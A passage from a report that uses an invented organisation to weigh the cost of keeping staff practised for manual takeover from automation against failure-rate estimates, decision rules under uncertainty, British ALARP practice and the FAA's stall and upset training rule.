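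The calculation also assumes that each clean year is independent evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed a 5 percent chance that a success makes another success more likely, for example because the tests are too similar. In their worst case, confidence in the software rose at first as clean tests accumulated, then fell towards zero, because a very long run of successes was better evidence that the tests were too easy than that the software was good. The ten invented plants run the same software, and if they also receive much the same inputs, perhaps none of them has met the unusual conditions that would make it fail. At the extreme, if all ten would always fail together, their 100 years of operation would provide only ten years' worth of evidence.

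### Updates and changed conditions

A record with no failures describes the version of the system that produced it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists software updates, retrained models, new hardware, and different cities and seasons as changes that can make past evidence less relevant. Assessors often keep all of the old evidence or discard all of it, and the paper looks for a defensible position in between.

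Its example is a driverless car that has operated safely in winter and is about to operate in summer, when dangerous conditions are less common. If the assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

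Zhao and colleagues had earlier examined a new version of the software. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs another 19 million miles, and if they are 80 percent confident, about 170 million. That is far more than the old version needed, because the assessors' strong belief in the old design doesn't carry over to the new one. They believe only that the new version is probably no worse.

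Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix could make software less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure. An organisation that uses an AI model from an outside supplier may have little control over when the model changes, so it may never build up a long record for any one version.

A rough way to allow for this is to count each old year as a fraction of a year. If the invented organisation has just installed a major update and counts each earlier year as half a year, it has 50 effective years. The uniform prior then gives a mean of 0.02, which matches the central estimate used so far, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.01, the break-even rate. One half is a judgement, and the more heavily the organisation discounts its record, the more the answer depends on the prior.

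### Near misses, fault trees, similar systems and experts

Near misses are more common than failures, so an organisation can count them. To estimate the failure rate, it multiplies how often each kind of near miss occurs by the estimated chance that it would have become a failure, then adds up the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed reactor events in this way since 1979, calculating how close each came to damaging the core. If the invented organisation has five near misses a year at each plant and each has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a failure, the failure rate is 0.01 per plant per year.

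The 1 in 500 is hard to estimate. Suppose the organisation takes it from its own record, in which 500 near misses led to no failures. A uniform prior then gives a chance of about 1 in 500, and the estimated failure rate is 0.01, the same as the uniform prior gave without the near-miss data. Counting near misses adds information only if the organisation can estimate the chance in another way, such as by replaying each event in a simulator with the last defence removed. The method also leaves out failures that occur without warning. A fall in reported near misses may mean only that staff have stopped reporting them. Zhao and colleagues likewise argued against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from driverless cars.

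A fault tree is a way to estimate a system's failure rate from faults in its parts. Analysts start with the failure they are worried about, work backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it, and combine the probabilities of those faults. If the main controller fails once in ten years and its backup fails to take over one time in 20, both fail 0.005 times a year. At that rate, the reserve would be worth only $1 million.

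That calculation assumes that the main controller's failure doesn't make the backup more likely to fail. If one in ten failures of the main controller comes from a cause that also disables the backup, such as a faulty update to both, the rate rises to 0.0145 and the benefit to $2.9 million. Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could establish that separately written programs fail independently at very low failure rates. One reason they might not, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one program is likely to be hard for another. A fault tree also leaves out anything its designers did not think of, and mistakes in the system's design are especially easy to overlook.

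An organisation can add up the failures and years of operation that other users of similar systems report, then use the totals as a prior. The four failures in 200 years in the earlier example could have come from such records. The main difficulty is deciding which systems count as similar. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there was no convincing measure of similarity for software, and that even a perfect history supports only a modest claim. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known beforehand, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure.

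Experts can combine evidence that doesn't fit into a formula. In structured expert judgement, each expert privately gives a range for the unknown rate and explains it. In Roger Cooke's widely used method, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they claimed. But someone who is good at estimating common faults may be no better than others at estimating a failure that nobody has seen. Experts with the same training may also share blind spots. Salako and Zhao described getting sound prior beliefs from people as an open problem for Bayesian methods.

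How an organisation combines experts' estimates can determine whether the reserve looks worth keeping. Suppose three equally credible experts estimate the failure rate at 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05. Their geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by large factors, is 0.01, at which the reserve just breaks even. Their ordinary average is 0.021, at which the reserve is worth $4.1 million a year. The ordinary average is the right one for a risk-neutral decision if each expert has a one-in-three chance of being right.

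### Break-even analysis

Since each of these methods has a serious weakness, the break-even rate is a useful starting point. US federal agencies calculate similar thresholds when they cannot quantify an important benefit of a proposed regulation. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, recommends a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to calculate how large that benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for counterterrorism rules, where it could estimate the cost of a measure but not the probability of an attack.

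*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Mark Stewart and John Mueller, 2013) applies the same approach to three measures against hijacking. It calculates how often an attack that would otherwise succeed would have to occur for each measure to be worthwhile. The threshold is one attack every 200 years for extra barriers that protect the cockpit when its door is open, and one every 50 years for a programme that trains and arms pilots. For the air marshal service, which cost about $1.2 billion a year, it is more than two attacks a year.

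The historical record suggests far fewer than two otherwise successful hijackings a year, but one in 200 years is easy to believe. The thresholds depend on how much each measure reduces the risk, which Stewart and Mueller also had to judge. That reduction corresponds to the recovery gain in a takeover reserve.

For the invented organisation, keeping people able to take over is worthwhile if failures occur more often than once a century, or once in 80 years if unneeded takeovers do $0.5 million of harm a year. The uniform prior puts the rate at exactly once a century, the Jeffreys prior puts it at once in two centuries, and the fault tree puts it above or below the threshold depending on what is assumed about shared faults. This evidence is too weak to settle the decision. Better information about shared faults could change the decision, but a few more years without a failure would hardly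 affect it.

The reserve is worth its cost if the mean failure rate exceeds the break-even rate of one a century, even if the actual rate is probably lower. Suppose the organisation is 90 percent sure that the rate is 0.001 a year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 0.1. The rate is then very probably below break-even, but its mean is 0.0109, so the reserve is worth slightly more than it costs.

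Break-even analysis can also make a weak case look respectable, because an advocate can show that a measure needs only one failure a century to break even and then simply call that rate plausible. For a system designed to fail once in 10,000 years, one failure a century is 100 times the design rate. The organisation still has to give a reason for believing that the actual rate is above or below the threshold.

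### Failures that can be counted and failures that cannot

Some failures of AI systems are common enough to count. An outage on 10 June 2025 disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours, and on 18 November 2025 a fault at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT and many other sites unreachable for several hours. Users notice such outages immediately and can record when they start and end. An organisation that depends on one of these services can estimate how often outages occur from a year or two of its own logs.

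Services can also disappear for reasons unrelated to their reliability. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using it. The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

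One suspension is enough for a rough estimate, but the estimate depends on which services count as comparable. If ten similar services had each been running for two years, the Jeffreys prior would give 1.5 / 20, or 0.075 suspensions per service per year. With five services, it would give 0.15. The rate may also change over time, since it depends on politics. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the relationship between the company and the administration afterwards as a "fragile truce".

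Suppose the invented organisation's automation relied on such a service, each day without it caused $1 million of avoidable loss, and practice raised the chance of avoiding that loss by 0.6. At 0.075 suspensions a year, each lasting 18 days, the reserve would be worth an extra $0.8 million a year. The order covered only Fable 5 and a closely related model, so an organisation that could switch to an older one would lose much less. The event is also weak evidence about skill decay, because no customer had used Fable 5 for more than three days before it was suspended.

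Wrong answers that nobody notices are much harder to count. A $500 million loss is hard to miss, but an organisation may not connect it to the automation. For example, if an AI system slightly misjudged thousands of loans, the bank might blame the economy when borrowers defaulted. Whether the bank recorded any failures would then depend as much on its checks as on the system.

If the organisation would recognise only a fraction d of its failures, t clean years count as d × t years. It can estimate d by planting errors, as in the tests of readiness. If staff catch 10 of 50 planted errors that resemble natural ones, d is 0.2, and 100 clean years count as 20. For unnoticed failures alone, the uniform prior would then give a mean rate of 0.05 a year, ten times the 0.005 that the organisation assumed when it split its failures into three kinds. Most of the difference comes from the prior, because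 20 clean years are too few to rule out either figure. If staff would never recognise such failures, d is zero and the clean record contains no information about them.

Counts of outages don't help estimate the rate of hidden errors when the two kinds of failure have different causes. A network fault or a government order is equally likely whether the model makes one serious hidden error a year or one a century. In Bayesian terms, the outage record is equally likely under every hidden-error rate, so it leaves the estimate unchanged. The advice a service gives while it is running may be accurate or dangerous, whether it goes down often or rarely.

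Outage data do tell the organisation something about hidden errors if the two have causes in common. A supplier that releases updates without enough testing might cause more of both, so a rise in outages would be some reason to expect more hidden errors. An outage caused by a government order would not be. The organisation would need evidence that outages and errors are linked, such as past updates after which both increased.

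Logging different kinds of failure together can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car's plans. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They found that a log recording only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. A takeover reserve's records also need to separate kinds of failure, because a year with four brief outages could have very different consequences from a year with four undetected errors.

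## Very large losses and decision rules beyond expected value

So far, this report has assumed a single figure of $500 million for the invented organisation's loss. A real loss of that size might include wrecked equipment, lost production and deaths, and the organisation has to put a dollar value on each before it can compare the loss with the cost of a refresher.

### Pricing damage, interruption and deaths

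Suppose an unrecovered failure at the invented organisation destroys $126 million of equipment, stops production for 90 days and kills 20 people. The damage is priced at the cost of repairing or replacing the equipment. The interruption is priced at the income lost during the stoppage, minus the fuel, materials and other costs saved, which here comes to $1 million a day. A machine's value already reflects the profit it would have earned over its remaining life, so adding that profit to the machine's full value would count the same loss twice.

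US agencies price deaths with the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 update, gives $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. That is what 100,000 people would pay in total if each gave $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Then:

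L = $126m + (90 × $1m) + (20 × $14.2m) = $500m

Deaths make up 57 percent of this loss, so using an out-of-date value for preventing a death would distort the estimate. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen with prices and real incomes. An analyst who used the 2012 figure would estimate the loss at $398 million and understate the reserve's benefit by a fifth.

The method suits small risks spread over many people better than disasters. Multiplying $14.2 million by 2,000 deaths assumes that one accident killing 2,000 people is as bad as 2,000 accidents that each kill one person. People who think the single large accident is worse can add weight for it as a separate item.

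### When the worst failures are the hardest to recover from

Failures also differ in size, so multiplying an average loss by an average recovery gain can give the wrong answer. Suppose nine in ten of the invented organisation's failures are moderate and practice helps a good deal with them, while one in ten is a disaster in which practice hardly helps.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Avoidable loss (L) | Recovery gain (g) | g × L | Contribution to the average of g × L |
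|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | $100m | 0.44 | $44m | $39.6m |
| Severe | 10% | $4.1bn | 0.04 | $164m | $16.4m |
| Average | | $500m | 0.4 | | $56m |

The average loss is still $500 million and the average gain 0.4, but the reserve now saves an average of $56 million per failure, down from $200 million. At the central failure rate of 0.02, the reserve is worth $1.12 million a year and no longer covers its $2 million cost. The break-even rate rises from one failure a century to one every 28 years. Holding a round every five years instead of every year would leave a surplus of about $0.1 million a year, but the $0.5 million of harm assumed earlier from unneeded takeovers would exceed that surplus.

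The difference between the two figures is the covariance of the gain and the loss, which measures how far they move together:

**average of (g × L) = average g × average L + covariance of g and L**

The covariance here is negative (−$144 million) because severe failures account for 82 percent of the expected loss but little of the recovery.

Whatever makes a failure large may also make it hard to recover from. People have little time to respond to a fault that spreads quickly, and they can't easily tell what is wrong if a fault disables the instruments along with the automation. Large failures can also be easier to recover from, if the most expensive ones develop over days and a practised person could stop them early. With a gain of 0.38 in moderate failures and 0.58 in severe ones, the average loss would again be $500 million and the average gain 0.4, but the reserve would be worth $5.4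 million a year.

An organisation that does not know which pattern it faces should test its staff separately on severe scenarios. For the yearly refresher in the table to break even, training would have to raise the gain in severe failures from 0.04 to 0.15 or, if the severe gain stayed at 0.04, raise the gain in moderate failures from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Risk aversion and the threat of ruin

So far the invented organisation has cared only about average results. An organisation that a single loss could ruin has a reason to pay more than the expected benefit, because losing its last $100 million would hurt it more than losing its first. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of its wealth is equally bad for an organisation however rich it is.

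In the starting case, every unrecovered failure costs $500 million. If practised staff recover from 45 percent of failures and unpractised staff from 5 percent, the reserve cuts the yearly chance of the loss from 1.9 to 1.1 percent, for an expected benefit of $4 million a year. With logarithmic utility, the most the organisation would pay for the reserve depends on its net worth.

| Net worth before the loss | Left after the loss | Most it would pay for the reserve |
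|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $4.5bn | $4.2m |
| $600m | $100m | $8.1m |
| $520m | $20m | $9.7m |
| $505m | $5m | $4.6m |

Risk aversion raises the price that the $5 billion organisation would accept by only 5 percent, but it doubles the price for the $600 million organisation. But the organisation closest to ruin would pay less than either of the two above it in the table, because practised staff still recover from fewer than half of failures, and when they don't recover, the money spent on the reserve comes out of the organisation's last $5 million. Briys and colleagues identified this problem with unreliable protection.

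An organisation that fears ruin therefore has a stronger case for insurance or a cash reserve, which provide money whenever the loss occurs, than for practised staff. If it could insure the full $500 million at a reasonable price, its risk aversion would add nothing to the value of keeping staff practised. But insurance may be hard to find for a failure that nobody has seen. Clarke (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance*, argued that prudential rules and gaps in information make financial institutions behave as if they disliked unknown probabilities, and that this limits the private insurance market. Insurance also would not prevent any deaths, only pay compensation for them.

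### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people would rather bet on an event with a known 50 percent chance than on one whose chance is equally likely to be 25 or 75 percent, even though the average chance is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which concerns the spread of outcomes and applies even when everyone knows the probabilities.

*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) uses a model in which a decision maker works out how well off they would expect to be under each possible probability, then averages the results, giving extra weight to the bad ones. This has the same effect as believing in a more pessimistic set of probabilities. Suppose the invented organisation thinks that failure rates of 0.001 and 0.039 are equally likely. The mean is 0.02, so the reserve is worth $4 million.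 If the organisation instead acted as though the higher rate had a 60 percent chance, the mean would be 0.0238 and the reserve would be worth about $4.8 million.

Pessimism does not always increase spending on protection. Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion raises demand for self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but can lower demand for self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. The takeover reserve is self-insurance against an automation failure. But recovery in the invented case is all or nothing, so the reserve is also self-protection against the $500 million loss, and the self-protection result is the relevant one.

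That result depends on how much the protection helps when the unknown probability turns out to be high. Alary and colleagues showed that demand falls if protection lowers the probability of loss by the same amount in every scenario. The spending then does not narrow the gap between good and bad scenarios, and a risk-averse buyer finds its cost hardest to bear in the bad ones. In *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, Snow (2011) found that demand rises if protection removes the same proportion of the risk in every scenario.

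The basic formula for the reserve matches Snow's case. If practice raises recovery from 5 to 45 percent, it removes 42 percent of the unrecovered failures whether the automation fails once a decade or once a millennium, so ambiguity aversion favours the reserve. This holds only if the recovery gain is the same at every failure rate. Suppose the gain would be 0.6 at a failure rate of 0.01 a year but only 0.2 at a rate of 0.03, because automation that fails often would do so in ways people cannot fix. The reserve would prevent 0.006 losses a year in both scenarios, so a risk-averse organisation would pay slightly less for it if it also disliked ambiguity. It would pay less still if the gain at the higher rate were below 0.2.

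It is debatable whether an organisation should act on this aversion. In the example above, it would spend as if the higher rate had a 60 percent chance while believing the chance was 50 percent. Experiments also suggest that what people will pay under ambiguity is a poor guide to the size of the risk. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that people offered more for insurance when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact. But raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on their offers, and worry explained those offers much better than their own estimates of the probability did. A manager who would pay the same for a reserve against a failure once a decade as for one against a failure every 10,000 years is not taking the probability of failure into account.

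### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Average losses are unreliable when the largest possible losses are far bigger than any on record. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the invented organisation's losses start at $100 million, and the chance that a failure costs more than x times that amount is x^(−1.25). The average loss is still $500 million. Only one failure in 316 costs more than $10 billion, but those failures account for 32 percent of the average. At the central failure rate, one would happen about every 16,000 years, so no operating record could confirm the organisation's figure for the average loss.

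The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that such tails are hard to rule out when people have to learn about a catastrophe from limited data. He supposed that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but that nobody knows how wide the distribution is. People estimate its width from n observations and a prior belief of strength k. Because the width could always be larger than they estimate, they should predict with a fat-tailed distribution called Student's t. The probability of a fall of size z in the logarithm of consumption then shrinks only in proportion to 1/z^(n+k).

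The value of having a little more to consume grows faster than that as people become poorer. In the standard utility function that Weitzman used, it is proportional to e^(ηz), where η (eta) is the degree of risk aversion. Each possible fall therefore contributes to the expected value in proportion to:

**e^(ηz) / z^(n+k)**

For large enough z, the exponential in the numerator outgrows the power in the denominator, however many observations people have. So the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

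Weitzman restored a finite answer by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. He based the limit on a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or the natural world. He thought this figure must be very large, and its size largely determines the result. The calculation also can't be trusted unless it includes extremely unlikely outcomes.

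William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem rests on very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^20. Societies do not behave that way, and he thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Much of Weitzman's practical point still holds despite this objection, since he also ended up with a finite limit.

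Nordhaus also checked whether past economic disasters had tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. Using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated the exponent of the tail, where a lower number means a fatter tail. It was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one higher than the exponent. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. But *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) puts the range of risk aversion in finance and macroeconomics at 2 to 5 or even higher, which includes the 3.4 that an exponent of 2.4 would require.

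For a takeover reserve, the most useful point in his reply is that a fat tail matters to a decision only if the decision can change what happens in the tail. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much society spends on deflecting smaller ones. In the fat-tailed example above, suppose practice is useless in failures that cost more than $10 billion and raises recovery by 0.4 in the rest. The reserve is then worth $2.7 million a year, whether the worst failures cost $20 billion or $20 trillion. Anyone who argues for practice because a failure could be catastrophic has to show that practised people could prevent the catastrophe.

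### Why several catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

In an example from Martin and Pindyck, two separate catastrophes are certain to happen in the future, and each will halve consumption unless society pays to prevent it. With risk aversion of 2, society would give up 33 percent of its consumption, now and in the future, to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only threat. With both threatening, it would give up 40 percent to prevent just one, because the other would make people poorer and each unit of consumption more valuable. It would give up 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the 80 percent that the two separate amounts add up to.

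If preventing each one costs 35 percent, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because each has a benefit of 40 percent. But society does best by preventing only one. After it has paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only 33 percent of what remains and still costs 35 percent.

Martin and Pindyck summarised the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured in utility. Starting with the most serious catastrophe and then considering the others can also lead to the wrong choice. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, society should prevent the most serious one if it can prevent only one. But it does best by preventing the other two, after which preventing the most serious one is no longer worth the cost. They also showed that many small threats cause the same problem as a few large ones. If preventing each threat is worth 2 percent of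 consumption by itself and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent only 17 of them when risk aversion is 2 and only six when it is 4, however many threats there are.

A single $2 million refresher is tiny compared with the economy, so the ordinary test still works for it. The rule matters when an organisation is considering reserves for dozens of automated processes and their combined cost would take a large part of its budget. The organisation should compare whole sets of reserves, because a reserve that is worth paying for by itself may not be once the others are funded. Other dangers do not make a weak project worth funding, though. Martin and Pindyck proved that society should never fund a project that costs at least as much as people would pay for it, taking all the other threats into account.

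### Worst-case rules

All the arguments so far use probabilities, even if they give some of them extra weight. An organisation that distrusts every estimate of its failure rate may prefer a rule that needs only a list of possible outcomes. The same distrust leads to a readiness floor, which requires a minimum level of unaided performance however unlikely a failure is.

The simplest worst-case rule, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Without a reserve, the worst outcome for the invented organisation in any year is a loss of $500 million. With a reserve, practised staff might still fail to recover, and the organisation would lose $502 million. Under maximin, the organisation would therefore decide against the reserve, even if it cost one dollar and worked 99 percent of the time. People who call for a reserve because they want to prepare for the worst case are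 usually relying on a different rule.

A less extreme rule is to plan for the worst failure rate instead of the worst outcome. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model of this kind in 1989. The organisation lists the failure rates it considers possible, works out the expected result of each action at each rate, and chooses the action with the best expected result at the least favourable rate. The 100 clean years gave an upper bound of 0.03 failures a year. At that rate the reserve is worth $6 million, so the organisation keeps it. But if the worst failures are also the least recoverable, as in the case where g × L averages $56 million, the reserve is worth only $1.7 million at the same rate, and the organisation drops it.

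This version assumes that only the highest rate on the list matters, so the choice of that rate determines the result. Evidence that lower rates are more likely has no effect unless it removes the highest rate from the list.

### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have been. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. This choice depends on both wasted spending and missed protection, whereas the worst-rate rule depends only on the bad end of the range.

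Suppose the invented organisation believes only that its failure rate is between zero and 0.03 a year. The table shows the expected net value of each choice at both ends of that range, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | Rate of zero | Rate of 0.03 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reserve | −$2m ($2m) | $4m ($0) | $2m |
| Drop the reserve | $0 ($0) | $0 ($4m) | $4m |

Keeping the reserve has the smaller maximum regret, so the organisation keeps it. If unneeded takeovers cause $0.5 million of harm, the maximum regret becomes $2.5 million for keeping the reserve and $3.5 million for not keeping it, so the organisation still keeps it.

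Here the rule makes the same choice as an expected-value calculation that uses the midpoint of the range, even though it seems to avoid probabilities. Whoever sets the limits of the range is therefore in effect choosing the estimate. Because net value rises in a straight line with the failure rate, dropping the reserve carries more regret than keeping it only when the midpoint is above the break-even rate of 0.01. With a range of zero to 0.03, the midpoint is 0.015 and the rule keeps the reserve. If engineers persuaded the organisation that the rate could not exceed 0.015, the midpoint would be 0.0075 and the rule would drop it.

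Minimax regret can also favour a compromise. If the organisation could buy two-thirds of the reserve at two-thirds of the cost and get two-thirds of the benefit, its largest regret would be $1.3 million, less than for either choice in the table. In practice, a reserve of that size would cost more than two-thirds as much, because the simulator costs the same whatever the size of the reserve.

A more serious weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the decision. Suppose a consultant suggests removing the manual controls. Compared with dropping the reserve, this would leave the organisation $3 million a year better off if the automation never fails, but $10 million worse off at a failure rate of 0.03. Removal is now the best action at a rate of zero, so the largest regret from keeping the reserve rises from $2 million to $5 million. The largest regret is still $4 million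 for dropping the reserve, and it is $14 million for removing the controls. The rule now favours dropping the reserve, even though nothing about the reserve or the failure rate has changed.

When minimax regret is applied to single outcomes instead of expected values, it ignores how likely a failure is. If a failure occurs that practice would have prevented, an organisation without a reserve has a regret of $498 million. If no such failure occurs, the regret for an organisation with a reserve is $2 million. Minimax regret would therefore keep the reserve at any price up to $250 million a year. Maximin also ignores the likelihood of failure, but it would reject the reserve at any price.

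### The British test of gross disproportion

British safety law takes a different approach, which still requires an estimate of the risk but allows it to be rough. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition, under which an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

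Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an employer may reject a safety measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a disproportion factor. The factor starts at 1 and depends on how severe and how frequent the consequences are. HSE has no formula for it, but as a rule of thumb its inspectors used up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

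According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the test subtracts an organisation's own savings, such as lower costs for replacing plant, from the cost of the measure rather than counting them as safety benefits. In the starting case, the reserve saves the invented organisation an expected $1.73 million a year in damage and interruption, which leaves a net cost of $0.27 million. It also prevents deaths valued at $2.27 million a year. The ratio of net cost to safety benefit is 0.12, so the organisation would have to keep the reserve whatever factor applied.

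The factor matters when failures are rarer. With a factor of 1, the break-even rate is the ordinary 0.01 failures a year. A factor of 2 lowers it to 0.0064, a factor of 3 to 0.0047 and a factor of 10 to 0.0016. The Jeffreys estimate from 100 years without a failure is 0.005 failures a year, which is too low for expected value to justify a yearly refresher but high enough if the organisation uses a factor of 3.

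When the worst failures are the least recoverable, the reserve was worth $1.12 million a year. If deaths make up the same share of that benefit as before, the organisation pays a net cost of $1.52 million for $0.64 million of safety, a ratio of 2.4. It would have to keep the reserve if a factor of 3 applied to its workers, but not if the only people exposed were members of the public at low risk.

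The rule assumes that overspending on safety is a less serious mistake than underspending, and that regulators can judge by how much. Critics can fairly say this leaves too much to judgement. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written with the nuclear industry and its regulators, acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. A factor of 3 has the same effect as tripling the value placed on each death, to $42.6 million at the US figure. The extra money could save more lives if spent on a cheaper safety measure elsewhere.

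An organisation that uses a disproportion factor should apply it to its mean failure rate. The upper bound of 0.03 is already three times the uniform prior's mean of 0.01, so applying a factor of 3 to the upper bound would give each expected death nine times its ordinary weight.

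## A regulator's calculation: stall and upset training for US airline pilots

In November 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots to recover by hand from stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far outside normal flight. The FAA (2013) published an estimate of costs and benefits with the rule, and so provided a real valuation of manual skill that pilots rarely use.

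The calculation covers manual recovery in general, whether or not any automation has failed. No automation malfunctioned in the Colgan or American 587 crashes. On USAir flight 427, which crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, the unit that drives the rudder failed, and the rudder swung to its limit, most likely opposite to the direction the pilots had commanded. The value of being ready to take over from failed automation is therefore only part of the total value calculated.

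The FAA's rule requires pilots to practise recovering from upsets, stalls and bounced landings in a full flight simulator. They also practise flying slowly, flying without a reliable airspeed reading, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. Other parts of the rule cover runway checks, gusty crosswinds and monitoring by the pilot who is not flying. In 2010, after the Colgan crash, Congress ordered the FAA to require stall and upset training, so the agency could not have dropped that training even if it had found that the costs exceeded the benefits.

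### What the training costs

The FAA estimated the cost at $274.1 million to $353.7 million over 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule* reported the upper figure, rounded to $354 million, along with the expected benefit of $689 million.

The rule adds 30 to 45 minutes to a pilot's recurrent simulator training and 90 to 135 minutes to the initial course. The FAA priced simulators at $500 an hour plus the cost of an instructor. The rule also adds half an hour of ground school to recurrent training and two hours to the initial course. *Qualification, Service and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (Thurston 2013), the economic evaluation behind the rule, assumed that pilots could do the ground school by distance learning. It left out the cost of flights and hotels because the FAA expected the extra minutes to fit into days that pilots already spent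 in training.

The FAA recalculated the total cost at two higher simulator prices and got $323.1 million at $550 an hour and $332.4 million at $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, so the airlines must need about 186,000 simulator hours over the decade. At $500 an hour, those hours cost $93 million, or 30 percent of a total of about $314 million. The price would have to rise to roughly $2,500 an hour before the total cost matched the forecast benefit, so testing $550 and $600 was never likely to change the finding that the benefit exceeds the cost.

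### How the FAA estimated the benefit

The FAA did not need to know how often pilots face a stall or an upset. It counted accidents, which are the failures that crews did not recover from, and judged how likely the training was to have prevented each one. This leads back to the basic formula. If unpractised crews recover with probability p₀ and practised ones with probability p₁, accidents without the training happen λ × (1 − p₀) times a year, and the training prevents a share (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) of them. Then:

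yearly benefit = λ × (1 − p₀) × (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) × L = λ × g × L

The method works only where there have been accidents to count. The invented organisation, with 100 clean years, has none.

The FAA found 11 relevant accidents between 1988 and 2009, which killed 601 people and seriously injured 48. It chose them by comparing the causes the National Transportation Safety Board had identified with what the new training would teach. The period starts with a Delta flight that crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 after its crew tried to take off with the flaps wrongly set. Starting the count at an accident makes accidents look slightly more frequent than they were, because the ten in the 21 years after 1988 give a rate about 5 percent lower than 11 in 22 years.

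Analysts then rated how effective the training would have been at preventing each accident, using a method from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry. They based each rating on the Safety Board's account of the accident, its findings on the causes and its recommendations. If the training had a 40 percent chance of preventing an accident, 40 percent of that accident's cost would count as a benefit. The cost includes deaths, injuries, medical care and the investigation.

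A regulator could credit several new rules with preventing the same crash. Thurston describes a new analysis that accounted for this overlap, with a table comparing the scores under this rule and two others, on pilots' rest and qualifications. Adding up the rules' separate benefits would count some crashes more than once. If three measures would each independently have prevented 30 percent of such crashes, together they would have prevented 66 percent, not 90.

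One can estimate the average score from the total. At the Department of Transportation's 2012 value of $9.1 million per death, 601 deaths in 22 years come to about $2.5 billion a decade. The forecast benefit is 28 percent of that. The true average could be somewhat lower, because the benefit also includes injuries and other costs, or higher, because the FAA phased the benefits in. The forecast is still moderate, since it implies that the training would prevent much less than half of the past loss.

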